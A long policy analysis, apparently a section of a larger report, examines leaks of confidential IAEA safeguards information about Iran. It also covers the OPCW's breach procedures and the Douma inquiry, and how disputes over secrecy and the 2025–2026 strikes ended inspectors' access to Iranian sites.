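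The Agency and Iran both had the text, and the six powers that negotiated the nuclear deal had endorsed it, according to the Associated Press. The leak could therefore have come from any of several capitals. Confidentiality can also hurt the Agency. Because the arrangement was secret, Amano could say the story was misleading but could not publish the text to prove it.

### Iran's declaration of 2016

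Most of the leaks so far involved documents the Agency wrote itself. But in July 2016 the press obtained part of a state's declaration, the kind of information safeguards confidentiality exists to protect.

Iran began provisionally applying its additional protocol on 16 January 2016 as part of the nuclear deal, and had to submit an initial declaration. Davenport (2016), in *Iran Requests IAEA Review Security*, reports that in June Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said more confidential information would soon follow and that Iran had demanded protection for its data.

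The Associated Press published its story on 18 July, based on a document that described Iran's plans to start phasing in advanced centrifuges in 2027, when some of the limits in the deal would expire. Readers could have used this information to estimate how fast Iran's enrichment capacity could grow, but not to build a centrifuge.

On 25 July Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran had written to ask the Agency to review how it gave "different experts" access to secret information. On 29 July the IAEA (2016) said that it had replied by letter, "strongly disagreeing with and rejecting" any statement implying that it had leaked information about the declaration. The two-sentence public statement does not indicate whether the Agency had checked who opened the file.

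There are still good reasons to believe the denial. According to The Forward's *State Department Denies ‘Secret Document’ in Iran Deal*, an unnamed diplomat who had worked on Iran's nuclear programme for more than ten years gave the document to the reporters. The US State Department said that it appeared to be the long-term enrichment plan Iran had submitted as part of its declaration. It added that the negotiating powers had reviewed the plan closely and that its content had been available to Congress several times, including before the deal took effect. Many people outside the IAEA could therefore have known the details, some of them before Iran sent the IAEA anything.

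Within days Iran had shifted its suspicion. On 30 July Kamalvandi said on state television that "our assumption" was that three countries had a role in the leak, according to Press TV's *3 states behind leaking data on Iran nuclear program* (2016). This may have been no more than an assumption, but it fits what the State Department said about the plan's circulation better than theft by someone in the Agency does.

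The case also shows a weakness in the rule that protects declarations. Even if the Agency keeps its copy safe, a state that shows the same plan to six governments to win their agreement can't expect the Agency to take responsibility for their copies. If the text then appears in the press, it may be impossible to tell which copy leaked unless each was marked differently.

### Accusations against named officials

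States have accused individual inspectors of disloyalty since at least 1991. In September of that year, David Kay, an American, led an IAEA team in Baghdad that found papers on Iraq's secret weapons programme. The team refused to give the papers up, and Iraqi forces surrounded it in a car park for four days. Kay later faced criticism over reports that information about the papers had gone to Washington before the IAEA and the UN had seen it.

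After the Gulf War, Kay's team worked under a Security Council resolution that gave it much wider powers than an ordinary safeguards agreement. Part of its purpose was to share the results with the Council's members. But if an inspector lets his own government see the results first, the inspected state can easily call him a spy, even if every document is genuine and the state has plainly been cheating.

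Iran has complained about Olli Heinonen, who headed the Department of Safeguards until 2010. In 2008, as part of his job, he briefed diplomats on the evidence of possible Iranian weapons work, and notes of the briefing appeared on the website of the Institute for Science and International Security. According to Common Dreams, diplomats who attended had compiled the notes, so the leak came from the audience and not from Heinonen.

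His later career is harder to judge. In December 2018 he co-wrote a study for the same institute about Iran's uranium mine, which the Agency had investigated while he was in charge of safeguards. Albright and Burkhard say that for its work on the mine, the institute translated and analyzed papers from the Iranian archive and checked them against Iranian websites and the Agency's own safeguards reports. That is a legitimate way to write such a study, and it gives no evidence that Heinonen broke his duty of secrecy.

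Even so, a former official who has read the confidential file knows which public documents deserve a closer look, and he may not always be sure where he learned something. Iran can therefore cast suspicion on almost anything he publishes, and he would find it very hard to prove that he used only open sources. A convincing accusation would have to identify a fact that he could have learned only at the Agency.

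In June 2010 Iran barred two serving inspectors. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of its atomic energy organisation, said they had made a false report and disclosed information too early. The dispute was about equipment they had reported missing from a laboratory in Tehran. The Agency stood by the report and expressed full confidence in both inspectors.

Iran charged that these inspectors misread what they saw in a laboratory and that they told outsiders about it, and the two charges need different evidence. The Agency can correct a misreading by going back to the laboratory, but an inspector who tells outsiders has broken an oath. Iran didn't need a reason to bar the inspectors, so the ban is evidence that it was angry with them, but not that they had leaked anything.

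### Intruders from outside

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published contact details of more than a hundred people who had worked with the Agency. The group wanted these people to call for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities. The Agency confirmed that somebody had stolen the information from an old server it had already shut down, but it did not believe the intruders had reached confidential safeguards material.

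The name and the demand suggest sympathy with Iran, but anyone can choose a Persian name, and neither shows that the Iranian government was involved. The direct loss was small, but the list could have been useful as a first step, since an attacker who knows which scientists advise the Agency can send them convincing emails or try to recruit them.

A year earlier, news agencies had reported that the Agency was examining whether Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors left unattended during visits. Iran denied it. Such tampering wouldn't require breaking into the Agency's network, and it could expose the sort of paper found in the Tehran archive, because inspectors have to know what they plan to ask before they reach a site and may carry those plans on their devices. But this is only one of several possible explanations for how Iran got the papers in the archive,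 and the reports came years after it obtained them.

### Did the Agency pass Iran's secrets to Israel?

Iran made its most serious accusation on 10 June 2025, the day after Grossi's remarks about the stolen papers. The Iranian news agency Fars quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source, whose claims TASS repeated in *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The source said Iran had captured a secret Israeli archive showing that the Agency had secretly passed Tehran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. The source also claimed that the Agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

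Two days later Iranian media published some documents as proof. One appeared to be a planning memo for a panel discussion at the University of Washington involving Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli ambassador to the Agency, according to Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster opposed to the Iranian government, described emails in Hebrew and what looked like a letter, dated 2016, in which Zafary-Odiz asked Grossi for a meeting.

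In 2016 Grossi was Argentina's ambassador to the Agency, not its Director General, so he could not have been handing over the Secretariat's files in that role. A letter from one ambassador to another asking for a meeting is routine. Iranian media also claimed that a man named "Ali" in one of the email exchanges represented the IAEA. JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel* called this unsubstantiated. The Jerusalem Post judged that the documents were public records of Grossi's visits or correspondence about routine consultations.

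These two outlets are sympathetic to Israel, so their verdict isn't neutral. But the published items, as all of these outlets describe them, fall far short of supporting Iran's claim. Iran would need to produce one of its own confidential letters from the Israeli files, along with some evidence that a member of the Agency's staff gave it to Israel. The letter alone would not be enough, because Israel might have stolen it from the Agency or from Iran.

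Iran then offered a different explanation. Channel 8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog* reports that in September 2025 Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, said Iran had obtained more Israeli documents and alleged that Israel had spied on the Agency. The material included private photographs of Grossi with his family, at Disneyland and at birthdays. Iran International reported that the ministry presented them as proof that Israel spied "on everyone".

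The photographs don't prove who took or stole them. If Khatib is right, however, Israel spied on the Agency and could have obtained Iran's letters without anyone on the staff giving them away. Israel could have spied on Grossi even if he was cooperating with it, since intelligence services also spy on their friends. But evidence of spying doesn't show that he cooperated, and Iran's public material supports the spying claim more than the cooperation claim.

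According to JNS, Grossi suggested that the material Iran had taken from Israel probably concerned the Soreq Nuclear Research Center, an Israeli site under Agency safeguards. If so, Iran may now hold safeguards information about Israel, which would have been taken from Israel rather than from the Agency. That October, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2025) was still blaming confidentiality failures for leaks that it said had helped saboteurs.

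### Where the failures lay

| Source of failure | Cases | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state | Papers of 2004–06; finding of May 2025 | Strong evidence that Iran had the papers, none in public on how it got them |
| Other governments | Notes of the 2008 briefing; declaration of 2016 | Diplomats compiled the notes, and a diplomat from an unnamed country supplied the declaration |
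| Outside intruders | Server in 2012 | The Agency confirmed the theft of contact details but not of safeguards files |
| Staff | Internal document of 2009; accusations against Kay, Heinonen, the two inspectors and Grossi | A staff leak is likely in 2009; there is some basis for the criticism of Kay; the other accusations are unproved |

The Parchin arrangement of 2015 doesn't fit in any one row, because the Agency, Iran and other governments all knew about it. The papers of 2004–06 are provisionally in the first row because Iran had them and benefited from them, but if an employee sold them, they also belong under staff. This loss, the worst known, may therefore have been an inside job, although nobody has publicly identified a suspect. If the Agency kept a record of who opened the 18 questions about Arak before 19 May 2004, and still has it, that record might narrow the search.

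## What happens to those who break confidentiality?

If the agency discovered that an employee had given Iran the IAEA's questions about Arak, its options would depend mostly on whether that person still worked for it.

### Staff who leak, and staff who have left

The Director General can discipline a serving employee, and can dismiss one for serious misconduct. The employee can appeal, ultimately to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a Geneva court that hears staff disputes from many international bodies. *Tip of the Month* (Fishman, 2021), a column for international civil servants, describes how this court treats secrecy in harassment cases. In one case, the tribunal accepted that an organisation could keep some of its investigation confidential, because the investigation report described every incident in great detail and the accused had a real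 chance to dispute the evidence. That balance would be harder to strike in a leak case, where the evidence might be a secret document or a tip from an intelligence service.

The Agency can refuse to rehire a former employee who breaks confidentiality, but only a national court can impose a heavier penalty, and he may be immune from prosecution there. Under the agreement on the Agency's privileges and immunities, officials are immune from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. Without this immunity, a government could arrest an inspector over a finding it disliked. The Agency must waive the immunity if it believes that the immunity would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the Agency's own interests.

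Selling a file is hardly an official act, so a court might decide that no waiver of immunity is needed. The prosecutor would still need a crime to charge. National secrecy laws mainly protect a country's own secrets, and the negotiators of the additional protocol left out Germany's proposal to extend those laws to breaches by Agency staff. The court would also want to see the leaked document and hear how the Agency traced it, which could reveal more than the leak did. And if the leaker gave the document to his own government and then went home, that government would have little reason to prosecute him.

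In the early 1980s the IAEA acknowledged that an inspector had passed secret Iraqi nuclear information to a member state, according to *تعهد آژانس بين‌المللي انرژي اتمي به حفاظت از اطلاعات محرمانه هسته‌اي ايران* (Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad, 2013), a Persian law article that cites the Agency's bulletin. The inspector was probably Roger Richter, an American who resigned in June 1981 and testified to a US Senate committee about Iraq's programme, shortly after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor. If so, the Agency could no longer dismiss him, because he had resigned, and the American authorities were unlikely to prosecute a witness whom US senators had wanted to hear. The episode makes it hard to accept Spain's remark in 1996 that the Agency had never had a problem with confidentiality.

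There appears to be no public record of the IAEA punishing anyone for leaking safeguards information, or of how any internal inquiry into the leaks about Iran ended. In a February 2021 letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran mentioned repeated complaints about former officials, the latest dated 7 December 2020. It requested a prompt investigation of Olli Heinonen, the former head of safeguards, and asked whether former officials could still get into GovAtom. The IAEA has not published an answer. Personnel cases are usually private, so it may have investigated some leaks without announcing it, but secret penalties do little to deter others.

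### Governments that leak

A government that leaks risks even less. The General Conference can suspend a member's rights by a two-thirds vote, on the Board's recommendation, but only for persistent violations of the Statute or an agreement made under it. The Statute doesn't require members to keep the Agency's reports secret, so giving one to a reporter probably isn't a violation. The diplomat who delivers it has immunity and may be following instructions.

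The Secretariat could make small changes to each mission's copy, so that a leaked text would show which mission it came from. This might embarrass a government into being more careful. But marking the copies would only work if the leaker passed on the text itself and not just the main figures, which are usually what makes the news.

### What an injured state can claim from the Agency

If the leaker is out of reach, the state might hold the Agency responsible. The Agency is a legal person and has promised in a treaty to protect the state's information. Ranjbarian and Kamalinejad argue that if the Agency breaks this promise, it is responsible under international law and Iran is entitled to take protective measures. Paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153 gives their argument some support, since it applies international law to claims between the state and the Agency for damage caused by safeguards, other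 than damage from a nuclear accident.

The UN's International Law Commission set out general rules on such claims in 2011. An organisation is responsible if it breaches an obligation through conduct that the law attributes to it. This includes anything officials do in their official capacity, even if they disobey instructions. The organisation then owes reparation, which may be money or just an acknowledgement or apology.

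Most leaks would make weak cases under these rules. The state would have to prove that the information came from the Secretariat and not from one of the many governments that had it. If an inspector sold a file for his own profit, the Agency could argue that he was not acting in an official capacity. If a foreign intelligence service broke in, the case would depend on whether the Agency had taken "every precaution", a demanding standard but not a guarantee against every leak. The state would also have to show what harm the leak caused. After sabotage, for instance, it would be very hard to prove that the attackers relied on a safeguards file when they could also have used satellites, defectors or their own spies.

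An injured state would also find it hard to get a court to hear its claim. The International Court of Justice decides cases only between states, and the Agency has immunity in national courts. The remaining legal remedy is arbitration under the safeguards agreement, but the two sides would have to set up a new tribunal for each dispute. There is no public sign that Iran has ever asked for one.

Iran's best claim would be about things the Agency does openly, such as giving the reports to states outside the Board and publishing them without Iran's consent. Iran would not have to identify a leaker to make either complaint. The Agency could reply that its members have long accepted these practices, and that publishing a report does little further damage once the press has it. Arbitrators might well find that the Agency had broken the agreement but award Iran no money.

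### A treaty with a procedure for breaches

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants and military sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its confidentiality rules are in an annex to the Convention, and the last of the annex's four parts covers breaches and alleged breaches (acts.co.za, *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*).

Under the annex, the OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation if he sees sufficient indication of a breach, or if a member state alleges one. He must punish staff who have broken the rules, and in serious cases he may waive their immunity. Member states must help him as far as possible. The detailed procedures are in a published policy that all the members approved (OPCW, 2019). The classification levels are also public: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected, in rising order of sensitivity.

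Article 15 of the additional protocol also requires the IAEA to have procedures for handling breaches, but they aren't public. A state that suspects an OPCW inspector of a breach has an advantage over one complaining to the IAEA, because it can cite a public text that obliges the OPCW's Director-General to investigate.

However, under paragraph 22 of the same annex, the OPCW is not liable for breaches committed by its staff. A state harmed by a breach can get an investigation and a hearing, but no compensation from the organisation. The abstract of *OPCW Responsibility vis-à-vis Breaches of Confidentiality by its Staff* says the OPCW's regime differs from those of other international organisations on this subject. IAEA safeguards agreements contain no such exclusion, so on paper a state has a stronger claim against the IAEA.

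The hearing would take place before the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members with backgrounds in fields such as law, the chemical industry and data security. According to the OPCW, the Commission can take a case when a member state is in dispute with the organisation over a breach, when two states both choose it to settle their dispute, or when the conference of all members refers a case to it.

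The Commission's members serve in a personal capacity, but governments nominate them and some are current diplomats. The OPCW reported that in 2017 they elected Alireza Jahangiri, Iran's ambassador to the OPCW, as chairperson. An early report by the Commission shows that it also worried about its independence from the OPCW's staff. It wanted the Permanent Court of Arbitration to act as its registry, because using the OPCW's own lawyers could look like a conflict of interest in disputes involving the organisation (OPCW).

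There is no public evidence that the Commission has ever decided a case. Its members practised handling a dispute at its eighteenth meeting, according to the OPCW (2016). They held a mock case in 2017 and another simulated exercise in 2018, when the OPCW said they were well equipped to act "if called upon". The OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page lists operating procedures, most recently revised in November 2022, and meeting reports, but no rulings.

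This could mean that the OPCW keeps secrets well, or that states prefer to fight in public. In April 2018 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read out part of a confidential laboratory report from the OPCW's inquiry into the poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England. He suggested that the poison was BZ, an incapacitating agent, rather than the nerve agent Novichok. The OPCW later explained that the BZ came from a control sample, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026). In an apparent reference to this affair, the Director-General, Fernando Arias, told member states that he did not think the Secretariat should enter into public discussions with them (Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*). Britain could have taken Russia to the Commission only with Russia's agreement or a referral by the conference.

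### The Douma inquiry

The OPCW did use its procedure for investigating staff, after a fact-finding mission to Douma, near Damascus, where an attack on 7 April 2018 had killed dozens of people. In its final report, in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. In May an activist group published an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from the scene. According to the assessment, somebody had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. A separate OPCW team later blamed the Syrian air force.

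Arias put his deputy in charge of an inquiry into the leak and hired outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people and searched email records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) concluded that two former inspectors had broken the rules:

- "Inspector A", the engineer Ian Henderson, wrote the assessment. He gave university professors a USB drive with Highly Protected files on it, used his personal Gmail account for the work, and showed drafts or versions of the assessment to people who had no need to know.
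- "Inspector B", the chemist Brendan Whelan, left in August 2018 but went on discussing Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom did not need to know it.

The inquiry did not find out who sent the assessment to the website. The investigators had too little evidence against either man. Neither would give evidence, and Henderson would not say which colleagues had seen his paper. The OPCW could tell former employees that they had a duty to cooperate, but could not make them.

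The report called the breaches deliberate and serious, but it did not mention waiving anyone's immunity. The OPCW censured both men, and Whelan (2026) says it also barred him from ever working there again, which was close to the most it could do to someone who had already left.

Whelan appealed to the ILO tribunal. Al-Bab, which is very critical of him, reports that in late 2025 the tribunal found that the OPCW had denied him due process and awarded him 20,000 euros in damages, after he had first asked for 350,000. Almassian, who sides with Whelan, adds that the tribunal set aside the disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022 because the OPCW had not properly informed Whelan of the charges before punishing him. The two sources disagree about almost everything else in the affair, but both report that the tribunal did not rule on what had happened in Douma.

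After about six years, the OPCW had not publicly identified who leaked the document to the website, and it had lost its case against one of the two men it punished. It had a detailed written procedure and outside investigators. It had also offered Whelan a chance to comment on the draft report but, according to the OPCW, he attached conditions that its rules did not allow.

Whelan also says that he tried to raise his concerns internally. In March 2019 he wrote to Arias that the final report had omitted the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of the deaths. He asked for a meeting, and in June Arias reminded him of his secrecy agreement. This is Whelan's account, and the OPCW replies that he had not seen the evidence gathered after he left. Even so, the OPCW's report cites his letter to Arias as a sign that he wanted continued influence over the investigation.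 Staff who see a private letter to their director used this way may decide to go to the press instead.

The affair doesn't seem to have reached the Confidentiality Commission. In April 2020, Syria, whose government was accused of the attack, sent the OPCW written questions about the inquiry and asked it to publish them on its website (Syrian Mission to the OPCW's *Note Verbal* (2020)).

### Would a commission have helped Iran?

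Iran proposed a similar body for the IAEA in its February 2021 letter, citing the OPCW as the model. The commission would monitor how the Agency protects confidentiality, settle disputes and recommend improvements. Iran also wanted a separate procedure for complaints about current and former staff, and a section on confidentiality in the Agency's annual reports. There is no public sign that the Board took up the proposal for a commission.

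A commission would probably have done little about leaks to the press. If governments are the main source of those leaks, Iran would have had to name one and get it to accept the commission's authority, or persuade the other members to refer the case. The commission would also have needed evidence from diplomats, whom it could not compel to testify.

It could have done more about the Agency's own conduct. Iran's disputes with the Agency over detail and publication are about how to interpret the safeguards agreement, and a panel of lawyers could settle them. Arbitrators could too, but a standing commission would be quicker to use and less openly confrontational. The Board might not welcome a ruling, since Iran could win on publication.

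A commission might also have helped when the two sides disagreed about facts. In 2016 the Agency denied leaking Iran's declaration, and in 2025 it said it had conclusive evidence that Iran held confidential Agency papers. The public could not check either claim. A few commission members could have examined the access records or the evidence in private and reported whether the material supported the Agency. Both findings might well have gone against Iran. But a government that had supplied secret evidence would be reluctant to show it to a panel nominated by governments, particularly if a member came from Iran.

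Iran's complaint about Heinonen would have been the riskiest to take up, because the letter names him but does not identify anything he allegedly disclosed. After the Whelan judgment, an organisation that punished a former official on such a vague charge could expect to lose a legal challenge.

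## Have disputes over secrecy cost the IAEA access or put nuclear sites at risk?

In August 2025, a dispute over secret documents left the IAEA unable to use two experienced inspectors in Iran. The Agency had a far greater loss after Israel and the United States bombed Iran that June, when it could no longer observe any of Iran's enriched uranium. Iran connects the dispute to the bombing because it says leaked safeguards information had already helped its enemies, but the material it has published falls well short of proof.

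### From the first strikes to the Security Council

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the Agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it. They were due there on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The attacks went on until 24 June, and the United States hit three facilities on 22 June. The IAEA says it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month.

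On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi replied that Iran would have to declare any material it moved. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation until the Supreme National Security Council, the country's top security body, decided that certain conditions were met.

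Iran and the IAEA spent August trying to agree on temporary arrangements. Iran's draft of 14 August would have required the IAEA to request visits to undamaged sites case by case. For the bombed sites, Iran would have sent a report within a month of concluding the deal and only then negotiated access. According to the IAEA, it replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances and asked for the reports on Iran's enriched uranium. On 1 September, the Secretariat received a note from Iran's mission, which the IAEA circulated as INFCIRC/1310.

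Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement on inspection procedures in Cairo on 9 September. European governments brought back UN sanctions that month over Iran's refusal to cooperate, and by November Iran was telling the Agency that any cooperation depended on Iran's Security Council, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). On 20 November the Board passed another resolution on Iran, and the same day Iran told Grossi that the Cairo agreement was "no longer valid".

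On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the Agency again stopped inspecting. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists the damage the Agency could see on commercial satellite images. The entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz were damaged, a heavy-water plant at Khondab was severely damaged, and a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr had been hit.

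The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, which passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that the 35th member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) says Grossi was also to send the Security Council two earlier resolutions and his latest report.

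The legal ground for the referral was the June 2025 finding, which concerned old uranium traces and not the lost access. In a statement to the Board published by the UK government (2026), the resolution's sponsors argued that the Statute had required the referral all along and that the Board had delayed it to give Iran time. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a political instrument and said Iran would cooperate only as far as circumstances and security allowed.

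### Which sites have inspectors seen?

News reports disagree about how much access Iran has given inspectors since June 2025. *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times on the Agency's report of 13 November 2026, says inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power plant in that time. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports only one visit, in September 2026.

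Both are wrong about the first eight months. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location. Thirteen of the facilities were unaffected by the June 2025 attacks, and the IAEA says its inspectors had visited 12 of those, as well as the smaller location, at least once by the end of February 2026. They started at Bushehr in August, then went to four facilities in Tehran, and later to four at Isfahan and a waste store at Karaj. They had not visited the Karun power plant, which is in the early stages of construction and holds no nuclear material. AP itself had reported most of this in February, in a story that Newsday carried.

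The mistake probably comes from a changed starting date. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) correctly described Bushehr as the only facility that inspectors had visited between the February report and June 2026. This was still true in November. Since the strikes of 28 February, inspectors have visited only Bushehr, on 1–3 June and 12–15 September.

No inspector has entered the eight facilities damaged in June 2025 since the bombing, and none has ever seen the new plant at Isfahan. These are the most important sites. The Agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium of all grades when the attacks began. Of the 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60%, it had verified 432.9 and worked out the rest from operating records. The Agency now can't say how much of the uranium is left or where it is. Bushehr, by contrast, runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%.

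The Agency wrote in the November report that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had diverted no declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. This is not a finding that Iran has diverted any. The Agency said it could send inspectors back at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for their return.

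It is hard to say how much of the gap the war explains. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described inspections inside Iran as impossible in September while the fighting continued, yet inspectors were at Bushehr within days. In a statement published by the UK government (2026), the four Western sponsors told the Board that no technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors from the bombed sites. They may be right about radiation and rubble, but the sites could still be attacked again.

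### What Iran says about secrecy

Iran's delegation told the Board in 2026 that earlier confidentiality breaches had disclosed sensitive information, which others then used to help sabotage safeguarded facilities. *Iran Accuses IAEA of Credibility Crisis Over Nuclear Site Attacks*, published by the Hezbollah-linked outlet Al-Ahed News, reports the claim but names no document, leaker or incident.

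Tehran also insists that the United States can get inspectors' information and might use it to find new targets, according to *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, from the Iranian news agency ABNA. The United States and Israel both officially receive the Board's reports on Iran, so they get some of this information without a leak.

Iran has also accused Grossi himself of disclosing safeguards information without authorisation. In interviews after the bombing, he said the uranium enriched to 60% was "still there, under the rubble or, in some cases, without rubble". Iran's mission in Vienna said his remarks broke both the safeguards agreement and the Statute, and that the Agency might bear international responsibility, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi's Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*.

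IMNA's article is undated. The remarks mention rubble, so they came after the strikes of June 2025, but they could be from before or after those of February 2026. Grossi addressed the subject again in June 2026, saying the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile was still where it had been, near the new Isfahan plant.

The date of the interviews matters because similar information became public on 4 March 2026, when the Board released the Agency's report of 27 February. In that report, the Agency named the tunnel complex at Isfahan as a place where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%, and said that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance. If Grossi gave the interviews after the release, he added very little. If he gave them before it, Iran has a better complaint, since the Agency knew where the uranium had been only because inspectors had gone there, and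 the secrecy clause in Iran's agreement has no exception for interviews. Iran has a weaker complaint about his guess at what survived, because he could have made it from photographs that anyone can buy.

In its latest complaint, a letter described in the November 2026 report, Iran objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It asked the Agency to make sure that nobody "disclosed, misused or exploited" the Agency's information. The request is reasonable, because a reward that size could tempt an inspector, a technician who services the cameras, or a diplomat with a GovAtom account, and the Agency has limited means of punishing any of them.

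### Did leaks guide the attacks?

There is one documented case of inspectors wrongly removing safeguards papers from a plant that was later bombed. After visiting the mountain plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, inspectors took some pages of its design declaration to Vienna, although the pages should have stayed in the Agency's working area at the plant. The pages described part of the interior. The Agency noticed, said it regretted the oversight, and returned them on 26 May, less than a month before American bombers hit Fordow.

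Apart from the timing, which looks bad, the evidence does not support the suspicion. An air force planning to bomb a plant inside a mountain would not have waited for a few pages to leave the plant in May. The Agency also says that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that the incident involved no breach of confidentiality. The second claim depends on what counts as a breach. Nobody has shown that an outsider saw the pages, but for twelve days they were not where Iran was entitled to expect them.

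The United States had been preparing for years. In September 2009, the American, British and French leaders publicly exposed Fordow, a few days after Iran first mentioned it to the Agency. After the June 2025 strikes, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that two officers had studied the plant for more than 15 years, including its ventilation shafts. Caine had an interest in making American planning look thorough, but his account fits what the three governments disclosed in 2009. Israel could also collect information inside Iran, as its 2018 theft of the country's nuclear archive shows.

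The new plant at Isfahan is a better test, because the Agency has never learned exactly where it is. Iran says the plant was "subjected to illegal military attacks". If so, the attackers could not have got its position from the Agency's files. The test isn't conclusive, though, because the Agency has been unable to confirm Iran's statement, and if the plant is inside a complex that was already a target, the attackers could have hit it without knowing it was there.

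The Agency's reporting also seems unlikely to have prompted the second round of attacks. The Agency sent its members the report naming the Isfahan tunnels on 27 February 2026, and the strikes began the next day, too soon to have been planned around it. The damage that the Agency had listed by early June was at Natanz, Khondab and Bushehr, not at the tunnels. However, the Agency relied on satellite images and on what Iran reported, so it may have missed some damage.

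Safeguards information could still have helped the attackers. Intelligence services combine everything they can get, and the quarterly reports gave them exact, checked figures on what each plant held. An analyst could have used those figures to decide which building to bomb, but her government would have received the reports officially. Iran needs to show that the attackers used information they had no right to have.

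Iran's case is more plausible for sabotage than for air strikes. A bomber crew needs the target's coordinates and depth, which satellites and geologists can largely supply. A saboteur needs details that an inspector might notice, such as which cabinet controls the power or when the night shift changes. Iran would still have to identify the detail the saboteur used and show that it came from the Agency rather than from an Iranian employee, who would have known far more.

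The evidence that could settle the matter is not public. The Agency could check who opened its files on Fordow and Natanz before June 2025. Israel and the United States have the target folders, which record the origin of each item. Iran has the results of its own sabotage investigations. It could also publish a safeguards document with proof that an attacker had held it. Its failure to do so counts somewhat against the claim, because it has heavily publicized much weaker material. The American reward is weak evidence either way. A government that could read the Agency's files would have little need to pay for information if those files were current, but they have been out of date since inspectors lost track of the uranium.

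### Why Iran closed its doors

If leaks were the main reason for Iran's refusals, the refusals should tend to follow leaks. Mostly they follow something else.

| Date | What the Agency lost | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The additional protocol, which Iran had applied voluntarily | The Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council |
| February 2021 | The protocol again, early notice of new plants, and access to centrifuge workshops | US sanctions and the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh |
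| July 2025 | All inspections, until late August | The June attacks |
| August 2025 | Two inspectors | The Fordow pages |
| November 2025 | The Cairo agreement | A Board resolution, the same day |
| February 2026 | Every site, until Bushehr in June | New attacks |

Iran took the February 2021 step as part of a wider decision to stop keeping its side of the nuclear deal. It was certainly concerned about secrecy too, since Ambassador Gharib Abadi had written his long letter about confidentiality less than three weeks earlier. Only the loss of the two inspectors arose directly from a dispute over documents, and even then Iran did not object to the inspectors until 14 August, after the war. The Agency called Iran's decision on the inspectors unjustified.

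Iran's own explanations also focus on the attacks. In November 2025, *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (Najafi, 2025) attributed the situation to the American and Israeli attacks. A year later, Iran, China and Russia jointly told the Board that inspections could resume fully only after the aggression ended, all threats were removed, and there were credible assurances that neither would recur. The conditions, as quoted in Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of 'Unprovoked Aggression'*, do not include confidentiality.

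Iran's complaint about secrecy is more than a pretext. In November 2026 its mission named the possible military use of inspections, alongside the attacks and threats, as a main obstacle to the Agency's normal work. The bombing made the old grievance much more serious, because a leaked list of uranium storage sites, which would have been embarrassing in 2020, could be used to choose targets after 2025.

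Article 68 of Iran's safeguards agreement requires it to report without delay on the condition of the bombed plants and the material in them, but Iran refuses to do so. It could send this report without letting inspectors in, so physical danger at the sites doesn't justify the refusal. However, in its resolution of 20 November 2025, the IAEA Board asked Director General Rafael Grossi to include the locations, quantities, chemical forms and enrichment levels of the uranium in his reports. Anything Iran declared could therefore reach the United States, which had bombed three of the facilities, in the next quarterly report.

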